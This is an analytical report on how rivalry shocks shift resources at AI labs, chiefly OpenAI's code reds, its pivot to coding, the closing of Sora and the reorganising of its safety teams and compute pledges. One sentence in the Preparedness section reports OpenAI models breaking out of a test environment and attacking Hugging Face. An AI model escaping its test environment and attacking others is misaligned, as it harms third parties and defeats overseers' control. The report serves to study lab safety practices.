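Vehicle inspection stations sell safety and pollution checks. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 private stations in New York State. The stations couldn't compete freely on price, and many drivers wanted a pass more than an honest result. Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of the cars they tested. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing their car, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The number of nearby competitors wasn't random, so other differences between neighbourhoods could explain some of the pattern.

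This finding applies less to AI labs than to the outside firms that labs might pay to test their models. If a lab can choose its evaluator, and evaluators need the work, then more evaluators could mean easier tests. A lab's own testers have different incentives because they have no customers to lose to another tester, though their managers can still pressure them.

Firms also cut safety when they are short of money. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates at American workplaces rose with a company's debts and after its cash flow fell, and came down when cash became more plentiful. Companies with more injuries were also worth less, so managers short of cash apparently saved on safety even though it cost their shareholders money later.

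That finding is about financial pressure, not rivalry. A sudden rivalry could create financial pressure if a lab lost enough customers to run short of cash. But a lab whose investors will still put in tens of billions of dollars isn't constrained this way, even if it has lost its lead. The finding becomes relevant when a lab can't raise money, or when its managers think losing ground will stop them from raising it. It also suggests where cuts would fall. Maintenance and training are easy to postpone because the accident they guard against may never happen, and a lab can postpone slow safety research for the same reason.

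### Boeing's 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 airliner with engines that used much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace its 737. In July 2011, American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets, and by the end of August Boeing's board had approved the 737 MAX, which put new engines on the old design. In terms of Bryan and colleagues' model, Boeing dropped a slow, valuable project for a quick one. Airbus's new product and the loss of a customer make this as clear a rivalry shock as any in the AI industry.

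The Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX with access to Boeing's internal documents. Their final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes how great pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and try to protect its schedule. Boeing had also agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the new model. This gave Boeing a strong reason to play down anything unfamiliar about the plane, including MCAS, software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. MCAS played a part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

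The committee's documents are much stronger evidence that the A320neo changed what Boeing built than that it caused the safety failures. The dates and Boeing's earlier plans leave little doubt about the change in what Boeing built. For the safety failures, investigators also blamed mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the employees doing this work who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, but nobody knows what the figure would have been without the A320neo.

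The pressure on Boeing's in-house testers is a fair comparison for AI labs, which also test their own products, usually with less supervision than Boeing had. The timescales differ too much for a fair comparison. Boeing took almost six years from the board's decision to the first delivery, and the pressure affected hundreds of small choices about cost and training. A frontier lab releases several models a year, so such choices have less time to build up, but people also have less time to object to them.

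### Microsoft's two months without new features

In 2002, Microsoft moved resources the other way, from new features to security. That January, Bill Gates, its chairman, told all staff in a memo to choose security whenever they had to choose between adding features and fixing security. Howard and Lipner, two of the company's security specialists, report in their first-hand account, *Inside the Windows Security Push* (2003), that Microsoft stopped all work on new Windows features in February and March. The whole Windows team took security training and then looked for weaknesses in the design, code and tests of the upcoming Windows Server 2003.

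The two-month delay seems to have improved security. Lipner and Howard later counted 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003, against 62 for its predecessor, Windows 2000, over a similar period after release. The comparison is Microsoft's own, and the company had made other changes between the two versions, so the delay can't account for all of the difference.

The trigger was two computer worms rather than a competitor's product. In 2001, Code Red (unrelated to the corporate "code red") and Nimda spread through Microsoft's software and did a great deal of damage. The research firm Gartner then advised businesses hit by both worms to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. Microsoft therefore risked losing customers over security, and new features would not have won them back. This fits Tsoy's argument that buyers reward safety when they are the ones harmed by a lack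 of it.

Microsoft could also delay other work with little risk of losing customers, because most of the world's personal computers ran Windows and few customers could switch within two months. Frontier labs' customers can switch models far more easily. A lab that stopped all product work for two months would probably lose some of them, unless its rivals stopped too or the customers were demanding the repair. Even so, the Windows push shows that a large software company can move thousands of engineers from features to security within weeks, so a lab that calls such a move impractical really means that it would hurt the business.

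## Documented product changes at AI labs after a rival's advance

AI labs have also moved staff within weeks of a rival's advance, mostly from one product to another. Much of the evidence comes from memos and meetings that insiders described to The Information or the Wall Street Journal. Other outlets repeat those reports, so ten articles about a memo may rest on one or two sources. The labs' own statements and release dates are public, but executives have reasons to make a response look calmer or more decisive than it was.

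### Google after ChatGPT

Most people considered Google the leader in AI research until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google then declared a code red, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten Google Search, Goldman reports.

Google hurried to respond with a chatbot it was already developing. Pichai said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched it a few months later, and that at the time it still had a lot of problems. So the shock seems to have affected the chatbot's timing more than the decision to build one. Pichai's remark is useful because executives rarely say what they would have done without a shock, but it also suits Google to suggest that OpenAI only narrowly beat it.

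It isn't clear what Google delayed to work on its response, or when that response ended. Goldman says only that teams probably spent their holidays on it. Google's first Gemini model came out a year later, in December 2023, and drew complaints about inaccurate images. Google's AI summaries in Search later gave some users advice to eat glue and rocks. Google was now releasing products with the kind of faults that had once led it to delay releases. Competitive pressure could be the reason, but ChatGPT had also shown that people would use a chatbot that made mistakes.

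### OpenAI and Meta after DeepSeek

DeepSeek said it had spent less than $6 million on training its model, compared with the more than $100 million OpenAI had spent on ChatGPT, according to Neowin's *Meta creates four 'war rooms' to unravel how DeepSeek is outperforming rivals*. Within days of R1's release in January 2025, Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers, according to reporting by The Information cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*. Two groups studied how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run, a third looked into its training data, and the fourth considered how to restructure Meta's Llama models. The Decoder, also citing The Information, reported that Meta's executives worried the next Llama wouldn't match DeepSeek's model.

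The known assignments all involved learning from DeepSeek, which Meta might have done without feeling threatened. A Meta spokesperson said the company regularly evaluated all competing models. The urgency suggests this was more than a routine evaluation, but the reports don't cover which projects lost engineers or how long the war rooms lasted.

Altman said in December 2025 that OpenAI had also declared a code red over DeepSeek, but what the company changed in response is not public. PC Gamer reported that he expects to declare one "maybe twice a year for a long time". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had already declared several. If code reds are that common, declaring one is weak evidence of an unusual shock.

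### OpenAI's code red of December 2025

On December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a code red to improve ChatGPT. Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on several benchmarks, and Gemini's monthly users had reached 650 million in October. Anthropic was also gaining business customers.

OpenAI's "code red" memo, which The Wall Street Journal saw, said the company would work on personalization, speed and reliability, and widen the range of questions ChatGPT could answer, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI's 'code red' forces slowdown in health AI agents*. The Information's account also included image generation, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans*. PPC Land reported that Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up daily calls for the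 people responsible for ChatGPT.

To make room for work on ChatGPT, OpenAI would delay advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and Pulse, an assistant that did research overnight and presented it in the morning. Bloomberg's own sources confirmed that Altman was redirecting resources and had called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT (*OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). The reported list of delays doesn't include safety research or pre-release evaluation, but safety work may still have lost staff, because the temporary transfers could have come from any team.

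Two OpenAI executives confirmed the outline. Fidji Simo, the chief executive of applications, said that more resources had gone to ChatGPT and that a code red helped define what the company could put off (quoted in Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it a way to force a company "doing a bazillion things" to focus (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*). Neither gave figures for staff or chips.

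GPT-5.2, the most prominent release of those weeks, is weak evidence about the reallocation. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that the model came out on December 11, but executives said OpenAI had been building it for many months and it would be wrong to see it as a response to Gemini 3. Some business customers had already been testing it for several weeks. The code red may have affected the launch date, but it can't have had much effect on the model itself. OpenAI moved the launch up, according to a report by The Verge relayed in iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red'* (2025).

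Smaller changes match the memo better. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list a new image generator on December 16, controls for how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds on December 19, and better memory of past chats on January 15. On January 10, OpenAI also reduced the time one of its models spends thinking because users preferred faster answers. Some of this work, particularly the image generator, must have been nearly finished before the memo, so the extra staff probably helped complete work already in progress.

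Altman told CNBC around the time of the GPT-5.2 launch that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT's numbers less than feared and that the code red would end by January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Altman had an interest in playing down the damage. But if his statement is accurate, OpenAI overestimated the threat, as the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey did. Ten days of extra work on ChatGPT can hardly explain why the damage was smaller than feared.

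Lightcap's remark suggests that OpenAI had taken on too much regardless of competition, and that the code red gave managers an excuse to cut back. MacRumors pointed out that ads could push users towards other chatbots, so OpenAI had reason to delay them then even if the advertising team had nothing to contribute to ChatGPT. A delay for that reason would still be a response to Google, but it would not have freed many resources.

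### Which delayed projects came back

OpenAI's release notes show what happened to each of the projects named in the memo.

| Delayed project | First sign of its return | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health | January 7, 2026: a health section opens to a small group, with a waitlist | July 23: it starts to open to adults across the United States |
| Advertising | February 9: a test begins in the United States | From April: OpenAI extends it to other countries |
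| Shopping | March 24: ChatGPT gets better at finding and comparing products | October 1: users can virtually try on clothes |
| Pulse | December 17, 2025: users can manage their scheduled tasks in Pulse | June 17, 2026: OpenAI announces that it is closing Pulse |

OpenAI's delayed health project came back after five weeks and its advertising project after ten. Both dates fit Altman's prediction that the code red would end by January, but they don't show how long the delays were, because OpenAI never published the original launch dates. By August 2026, advertising in ChatGPT had expanded to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

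The delayed health and shopping agents are harder to trace. The health section answers questions using a person's medical records, which may be less than the "agent" in the memo. OpenAI had released a shopping research tool on November 24, a week before the code red, so Altman must have delayed something more ambitious. In March, OpenAI shifted from handling purchases itself towards helping people browse. The code red seems to have only paused work on health and advertising, but it may have begun a retreat from shopping.

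OpenAI never released Pulse beyond its expensive Pro plan. It said in *ChatGPT Pulse* that people wanted proactive help they could steer, and it moved the daily briefings into scheduled tasks, which cheaper plans also include. In September it introduced "dots", agents that keep working on a user's goals between conversations. Dots do much more than Pulse did, so the code red may have delayed one proactive assistant without reducing OpenAI's interest in the idea. Pulse might also have failed even without the code red.

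### OpenAI's turn to coding in March 2026

OpenAI's next big reallocation had no clear starting date, because Anthropic had been winning over programmers and businesses for months with Claude Code and Cowork, a similar tool for office work. In mid-March 2026, Simo told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's success should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI could not afford to be distracted by "side quests", according to Quartz, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Altman and Chen were deciding which work to cut. Simo said the company was acting as if it were in a code red.

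Anthropic's success built up slowly, but it still counts as a rivalry shock if it surprised OpenAI's managers, as the phrase "wake-up call" suggests. The March meeting sped up a change of direction that had begun several months earlier. In December, Lightcap was already talking about more investment in business tools and in long, complex tasks. OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex, its coding agent, on February 2, and hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent OpenClaw, the same month. GPT-5.4, a model aimed at professional work, followed on March 5.

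OpenAI gave higher priority to coding agents and business products. Codex, its coding agent, had more than two million weekly users by then, about four times as many as in January. To win over large companies, OpenAI was placing its own engineers with consulting firms. It also announced partnerships to promote Frontier, a platform for business agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*.

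The product most affected was Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated video. On March 24, OpenAI announced that it would close the app and withdraw the model from developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. The closure ended a planned deal in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion, though no money had changed hands. The app closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the date developer access ends. At the March 24 staff meeting, OpenAI also announced that other executives would take over safety oversight from Altman.

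OpenAI was selective about agents even while it made them a priority. Its agent mode, which could use a web browser, reportedly lost most of its users because people didn't know what it was for. In July, OpenAI announced that it would retire its Atlas browser and build similar features into ChatGPT and Codex.

OpenAI kept to its new priority. In July, it released ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer office tasks, and combined it with Codex and the chatbot in one desktop app. In late October, it doubled the amount of Work and Codex use included in some of its plans. But Simo's pause on side quests, reported in Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, was shorter or narrower than it sounded, because OpenAI launched a personal finance feature in May, restaurant reservations in August and virtual clothes fitting in October. Apparently the company had either found enough people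 to work on these features alongside coding or never stopped working on them.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Sora was already struggling before the March meeting. It had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January 2026 its downloads had fallen by 45%. Its active users had dropped from about a million to about half a million and never recovered, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that the model by then ranked 19th on a leaderboard of video generators, behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google.

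Sora lost about $1 million a day, or about $365 million a year. That is less than 4% of the nearly $10 billion in revenue that OpenAI had predicted from ChatGPT for 2025, so OpenAI could probably have afforded the losses. It was shorter of chips than of money, and each video took minutes to generate and used far more computing power than text or images did.

OpenAI needed chips to run a new model, code-named Spud, that it was about to launch for its coding and business products. It had reportedly moved Sora's computing power to Spud before it announced Sora's closure. Several articles based on the same Wall Street Journal investigation emphasize different causes for the closure. The Decoder calls pressure from Anthropic decisive, while Tangermann, in *Slopped Out*, and Gizmodo put the shortage of chips first. Because these articles rely on the same investigation, they can't confirm each other.

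OpenAI did not mention a rival when it explained why it was closing Sora. Its statement to CBS News, in *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, cited focus and growing demand for computing power, and said the Sora researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave a research reason. He told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models could go was settled and that they would lead to AGI. According to a transcript on Versolexis, he added that OpenAI needed to focus mainly on the GPT models for the moment. OpenAI might have made that bet without Anthropic, but a company would also rather give this kind of explanation than say a competitor was winning.

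OpenAI's planned share listing may have contributed to its decision to drop Sora. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list, without firm dates, and Axios suggested that Sora was an obvious first cut because it lost money and raised copyright and safety problems. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention a listing. Legal caution alone doesn't convincingly explain the decision, since OpenAI moved resources to agents that act on a user's behalf, which create new and untested liabilities. A listing would give OpenAI a good reason to stop losing money on Sora, but Anthropic's success would also worry investors, so the effect of the listing is hard to separate from the effect of competition.

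The sequence of events is better evidence of OpenAI's reasons than the executives' explanations. Sora's downloads had collapsed by January, yet in mid-March OpenAI still planned to move video generation into ChatGPT. About a week later it dropped that plan too, deciding not to pay to train the new model the Sora team had proposed for it. Sora's popularity is unlikely to have changed much in that week. The need to find chips for Spud better explains the timing, and Sora's weak numbers explain why OpenAI took them from Sora. Anthropic's success helps explain why OpenAI prioritized Spud and the coding products over Sora.

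Without competition from Anthropic, OpenAI might well have closed Sora later, or kept a smaller version inside ChatGPT. The case is good evidence that competition affected how OpenAI allocated its chips. It is weaker evidence that competition ended a successful product, because Sora was not doing well.

### Google and xAI in 2026

Anthropic's lead in coding put pressure on other labs too. Google DeepMind formed a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to improve its coding models, The Information reported, as summarized in Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*. DeepMind's researchers reportedly thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than Gemini. Google co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, were directly involved. The team's end date and the work its members set aside to join it are not known.

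Google also wanted models that could write code for its own engineers, which meant training them on Google's internal code. Better coding agents speed up a lab's own work, so it has reason to build them even if it never expects to take a customer from Anthropic. Google may have learned from Anthropic's success how much there was to gain.

At xAI, evidence of a response to a rival is hard to separate from an internal crisis. In March 2026, a month after SpaceX acquired the company, Elon Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was rebuilding from the foundations, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk admitted that its model, Grok, trailed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and aimed to catch up by the middle of the year. xAI hired two senior executives from Cursor, a coding startup, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*.

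Six of xAI's twelve co-founders had left since January, and only two remained besides Musk. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) linked the rebuilding to these departures. The merger was another reason to reorganize. The two hires suggest that coding became more important, but hiring from outside doesn't show that any other project lost resources. There is no equally well-documented case from Meta in 2026.

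### When agent products gain and when they lose

In all of these cases, a lab seems to have moved resources towards whatever its rival was doing better. If so, labs move resources to agent products when a rival has the better agent, and away from them when it has the better chatbot.

| Case | Where the rival was ahead | What gained | Effect on agent products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, December 2022 | A public chatbot | Google's own chatbot | None reported |
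| Meta, January 2025 | Cheap training | Study of DeepSeek's methods | None reported |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Model quality and image generation | ChatGPT | Delays to health and shopping agents and Pulse |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Coding and business tools | Codex and business products | Coding agents gained; purchases through ChatGPT lost |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Coding | Coding models | Probably a gain |
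| xAI, March 2026 | Coding | Coding, through new hires | Probably a gain |

The December case is a poor test of the idea that labs follow their rivals. ChatGPT was by far OpenAI's most important product, so a company simply defending its main business would have done the same thing. March is a better test, because Codex had about two million weekly users, while ChatGPT had had 800 million a few months earlier. A lab protecting only its largest product would not have turned to coding. OpenAI may have done so for the revenue, since businesses pay well for coding tools. But that motive is hard to distinguish from following the rival, because Anthropic's sales showed how much businesses would pay.

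Video is a clear exception. Four competitors had better models than Sora, and OpenAI responded by leaving the market. A lab that falls behind therefore commits resources to catching up only if its managers believe that the market is worth winning and that they can win it with the chips they have.

We also can't tell from this idea which rival a lab will respond to. By some estimates, Anthropic's share of the business market for coding had already passed OpenAI's when Altman declared a code red about ChatGPT. Google's advance came on a known date, with benchmark scores and a jump in its share price, while Anthropic's was gradual. Perhaps managers react faster to a sudden loss of status than to a slow loss of customers, but two episodes at one company are too few to tell. The sample is also biased, because when a lab doesn't react to a rival's release, there is no memo to leak to reporters.

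For safety, whether models get better at acting on their own matters more than whether a particular agent product comes out on time. OpenAI delayed its health and shopping agents in the same month it released GPT-5.2, which its customers found better at using software tools than earlier models. The delay did little to slow agentic capability, since the chatbot and the agents run on the same models. A shock like Anthropic's rise affects that capability more directly, because it leads labs to move chips and researchers to models that write code and carry out long tasks. Those skills carry over to every other agent built on the same model.

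## What happened to safety teams and their computing power

Safety teams can lose people, chips or authority even if they don't appear in a leaked memo like the one from December 2025. OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams repeatedly since 2023.

| Date | Change at OpenAI | Nearby competitive event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | It announces the Superalignment team and promises it computing power | Google is trying to catch up with ChatGPT |
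| Late 2023 | Three new teams replace the trust and safety team | Google releases its first Gemini model |
| May 2024 | It closes Superalignment | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| October 2024 | It closes the AGI Readiness team | OpenAI released o1 a month earlier |
| February 2026 | It closes the Mission Alignment team | Claude Code is winning business customers |
| March 2026 | Sam Altman gives up direct oversight of safety | OpenAI's managers call Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" |
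| July 2026 | Safety teams move under a head of research | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and starts a price war |

In three of these rows, the nearby event is OpenAI's own release. OpenAI was putting pressure on its rivals at those times, though it may also have been under pressure itself.

### The pledge of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to this problem over four years. It called the new team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so the promise covered work on the problem in general, not only that team's work.

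The team never got close to 20%. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the allocation at between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips, including requests for extra ones between quarterly budgets. The team still published some research, such as a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

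Whether this broke the promise depends on what the promise meant. According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and the bulk in the fourth year. An allocation of 1% to 2% falls short of the first two readings but fits the last one. On that reading, OpenAI would still have to provide 14% to 17% of its 2023 stock in the final year. It had added so many chips by the end of 2025 that this would take about 1% of its capacity or less. A lab that promises a share of its current chips can therefore give up a much smaller share of its capacity by waiting while its stock grows.

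Compute that arrives late is probably also less useful. In the baseline version of Gan's model, safety research gets a larger share of compute early on. Gan also found that, among the fixed shares he tested, a lab loses little by committing to one before it knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capability. If that is right, OpenAI could have set a yearly figure in 2023 without knowing exactly what the team would do with it.

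OpenAI said in 2024 that it was still upholding the commitment. That could be true if work by other teams counts, or if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later. Without a published account of how the compute was used, outsiders can't check either possibility.

The evidence that rivalry caused the refusals is weak. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. A sixth said the shortages had existed from the start. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Google released its first Gemini model in December 2023, and pressure from Google could also have worsened the shortages around then. But the loss of Sutskever's influence is a more direct explanation, and it comes from people who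 saw the requests fail.

### Closing a team is not the same as cutting its work

When a lab closes a safety team, its members may continue the same work elsewhere. A lab can also cut a team's people, chips or authority without closing it. Superalignment lost its arguments over chips while it still had its name, Leike as its leader and a public promise behind it.

OpenAI has also ended a team without an obvious loss to safety. In 2023 it gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced the division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, and Preparedness would assess the models' risks. Counting only closures would make this look like a loss, although OpenAI now had three safety teams.

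The end of Superalignment in May 2024 is harder to interpret. Sutskever's departure became public the same week GPT-4o launched, and Leike resigned at almost the same time. OpenAI then told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) noted Bloomberg's report that the team's work would become part of the company's broader research. Lawfare published a harsher interpretation, that OpenAI had apparently stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously.

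The closure followed directly from the loss of both leaders. OpenAI was also under competitive pressure that week. Fortune (2024) described the company as needing billions from investors and therefore having to keep delivering results ahead of rivals such as Google, but OpenAI had needed those billions for some time.

The AGI Readiness team, which worked on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, also closed when its leader left. Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024 and said that the company's new chief economist would take over part of the work. Fortune (2024) reported that he didn't say where the rest of the team would go, and that he had run into problems over research he wanted to publish. Since OpenAI had just released o1 and was ahead of its rivals in reasoning models, friction inside the company explains this closure better than sudden competitive pressure does.

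Mission Alignment may not have been a safety research team. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group of seven that promoted the company's stated mission. Çıtak (2026) reports in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that OpenAI told reporters the change was routine and the staff would do similar work in their new roles. Even if all seven had stopped that work, technical safety research would have lost little. In the same month, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, which is hard to reconcile with a general retreat from safety under pressure from Anthropic.

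### Who oversees safety

On March 24, 2026, the day OpenAI announced it would close Sora, Altman told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The Information reported that he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. This is the clearest case of reallocation involving safety, because Altman himself said what he would focus on instead.

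Rivalry is a plausible cause. The wake-up call over Anthropic had come earlier that month, and OpenAI needed more chips to compete. But OpenAI also needed chips to serve its growing number of users, and it was preparing to list its shares. It is also unclear whether the change hurt safety, since an executive with time for the job may do it better than a chief executive who is busy raising money.

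By July OpenAI's safety teams were under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reports Chen's explanation that OpenAI was training models much faster, that "release cycles have come down greatly", and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever.

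Chen's memo is the only record here in which the company itself links the reorganisation to speed, but it doesn't link that speed to rivals. Better research tools also let a lab train models faster, and a lab with no competitors would probably use them too. Still, OpenAI started a price war against Anthropic that summer, so competition probably had some effect on its release schedule.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, but OpenAI denied this. Both sides agree that separate senior people were now responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI said they all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

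OpenAI reportedly called the change streamlining and gave no reason beyond efficiency. The change came after Altman, responding to competition with Anthropic, had told staff to drop side quests, and managers may have come to see Preparedness as one. It may also have been a response to a recent security incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The timing therefore doesn't establish that the rivalry caused the change.

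The evidence of a competitive motive is better for the wider turnover in management. A source told Axios that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was building a leadership team that he hoped would help OpenAI overtake Anthropic among business customers. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of safety and ethics among those who had left, along with the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Brockman's aim could explain why the chief revenue officer left, but it doesn't obviously explain the safety departures.

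### Inside research or apart from it

Chen argues for putting safety staff inside research because it gives them an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. A separate team often sees a model after most of those decisions have been made. After Superalignment closed, several safety experts told The Information's Aaron Holmes that separating the team might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can set safety researchers and other staff against each other.

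Critics of the 2026 merger, as reported by The Next Web, reply that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. Its boss is also responsible for finishing the model. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* similarly argues that the reporting line matters more than how many safety leaders have left. Many of Boeing's in-house certification staff reported undue pressure, a warning of what can happen when testers work for the people who have to meet the deadline.

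The two arrangements would probably fail in different ways after a rivalry shock. If safety researchers sit inside a model team, a manager who redirects the team redirects them as well, and there is no team closure for the news to report. A separate team keeps its staff but still has to ask for chips, and Superalignment's experience shows that independence helps little if the request is refused. The case for integration is strongest for research that makes the next model behave better. It is much weaker for the decision to hold a model back, because the people who judge the risk need a boss who is free to agree with them.

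### Why safety staff left

After he resigned, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Kahn reported that Altman and Brockman thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They also said they put more faith in testing models under development than in theories about how to make future ones safe.

That disagreement about which research works gives OpenAI a reason unrelated to rivals to spend less on Superalignment. Altman also told the New Yorker that his "vibes" don't match much of traditional AI safety, according to Tech Brew. A company led by someone with that view might have given the team too few resources even without competition from Google or Anthropic.

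Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, blamed competition more directly. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, and said staff had an incentive to conclude that OpenAI ought to win the race to AGI. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest systems and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

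David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. He complained that the company moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also objected to OpenAI's method of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards, which he said would inevitably lead to occasional failures. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A lab without rivals could use the same release method, so only his complaint about pace bears on competition.

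Leike, Kokotajlo and Robinson all described a lasting preference for products or speed. If they are right, competition may have weakened safety work at OpenAI for years, but that isn't the effect of a sudden shock. They are also a selected group, since people who were satisfied with their computing power and their managers had no reason to resign in public.

Researchers who leave one lab can also continue their work at another. Two senior safety researchers, Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, left OpenAI for Anthropic (Fortune, 2024), so the total amount of safety research may not have changed much. Schulman said he wanted to focus more on alignment. In February 2026, however, researchers working on safeguards left both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*).

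Many other staff were leaving too. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI by August 2026, and xAI lost six of its twelve co-founders in about two months. To show that pressure drives out safety staff in particular, an analyst would need departure rates for safety and capability researchers at the same lab, before and after a shock. An analyst also can't tell from OpenAI's history whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI protected their safety staff when they fell behind.

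### Safety's share of a lab's resources

The available figures measure such different things that they can't form a trend.

| Figure | How it was counted | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, OpenAI's pledge | Share of the compute secured by July 2023, over four years | All the capacity that OpenAI added later |
| 1% to 2%, Superalignment's reported allocation | An account in the press, with no published method | Safety work by other teams |
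| 6%, Anthropic in July 2026 | The company's estimate of its research and development compute in one week | Chips that serve customers, and other weeks |
| About 20%, OpenAI's monitoring in August 2026 | Extra compute relative to the activity it monitors | Safety research, and activity without monitoring |
| From about 30 people to about 16, OpenAI in 2024 | Kokotajlo's count of staff working on AGI safety | Staff working on the safety of current models |

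*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a different use of computing power from the one in OpenAI's earlier 20% pledge. Monitoring catches bad behaviour in existing models, while the pledge was for research on controlling much stronger ones. A lab can increase monitoring while cutting that research, so the overhead figure doesn't show that OpenAI kept its pledge.

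Kokotajlo's count is the only one here that compares two dates, and it shows a fall of nearly half. It comes from a single former employee who was critical of the company and had left in April, before most of that summer's departures. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Even so, the count is better evidence of a real loss than any of the team closures, because people who have left the company can't continue its work on another team.

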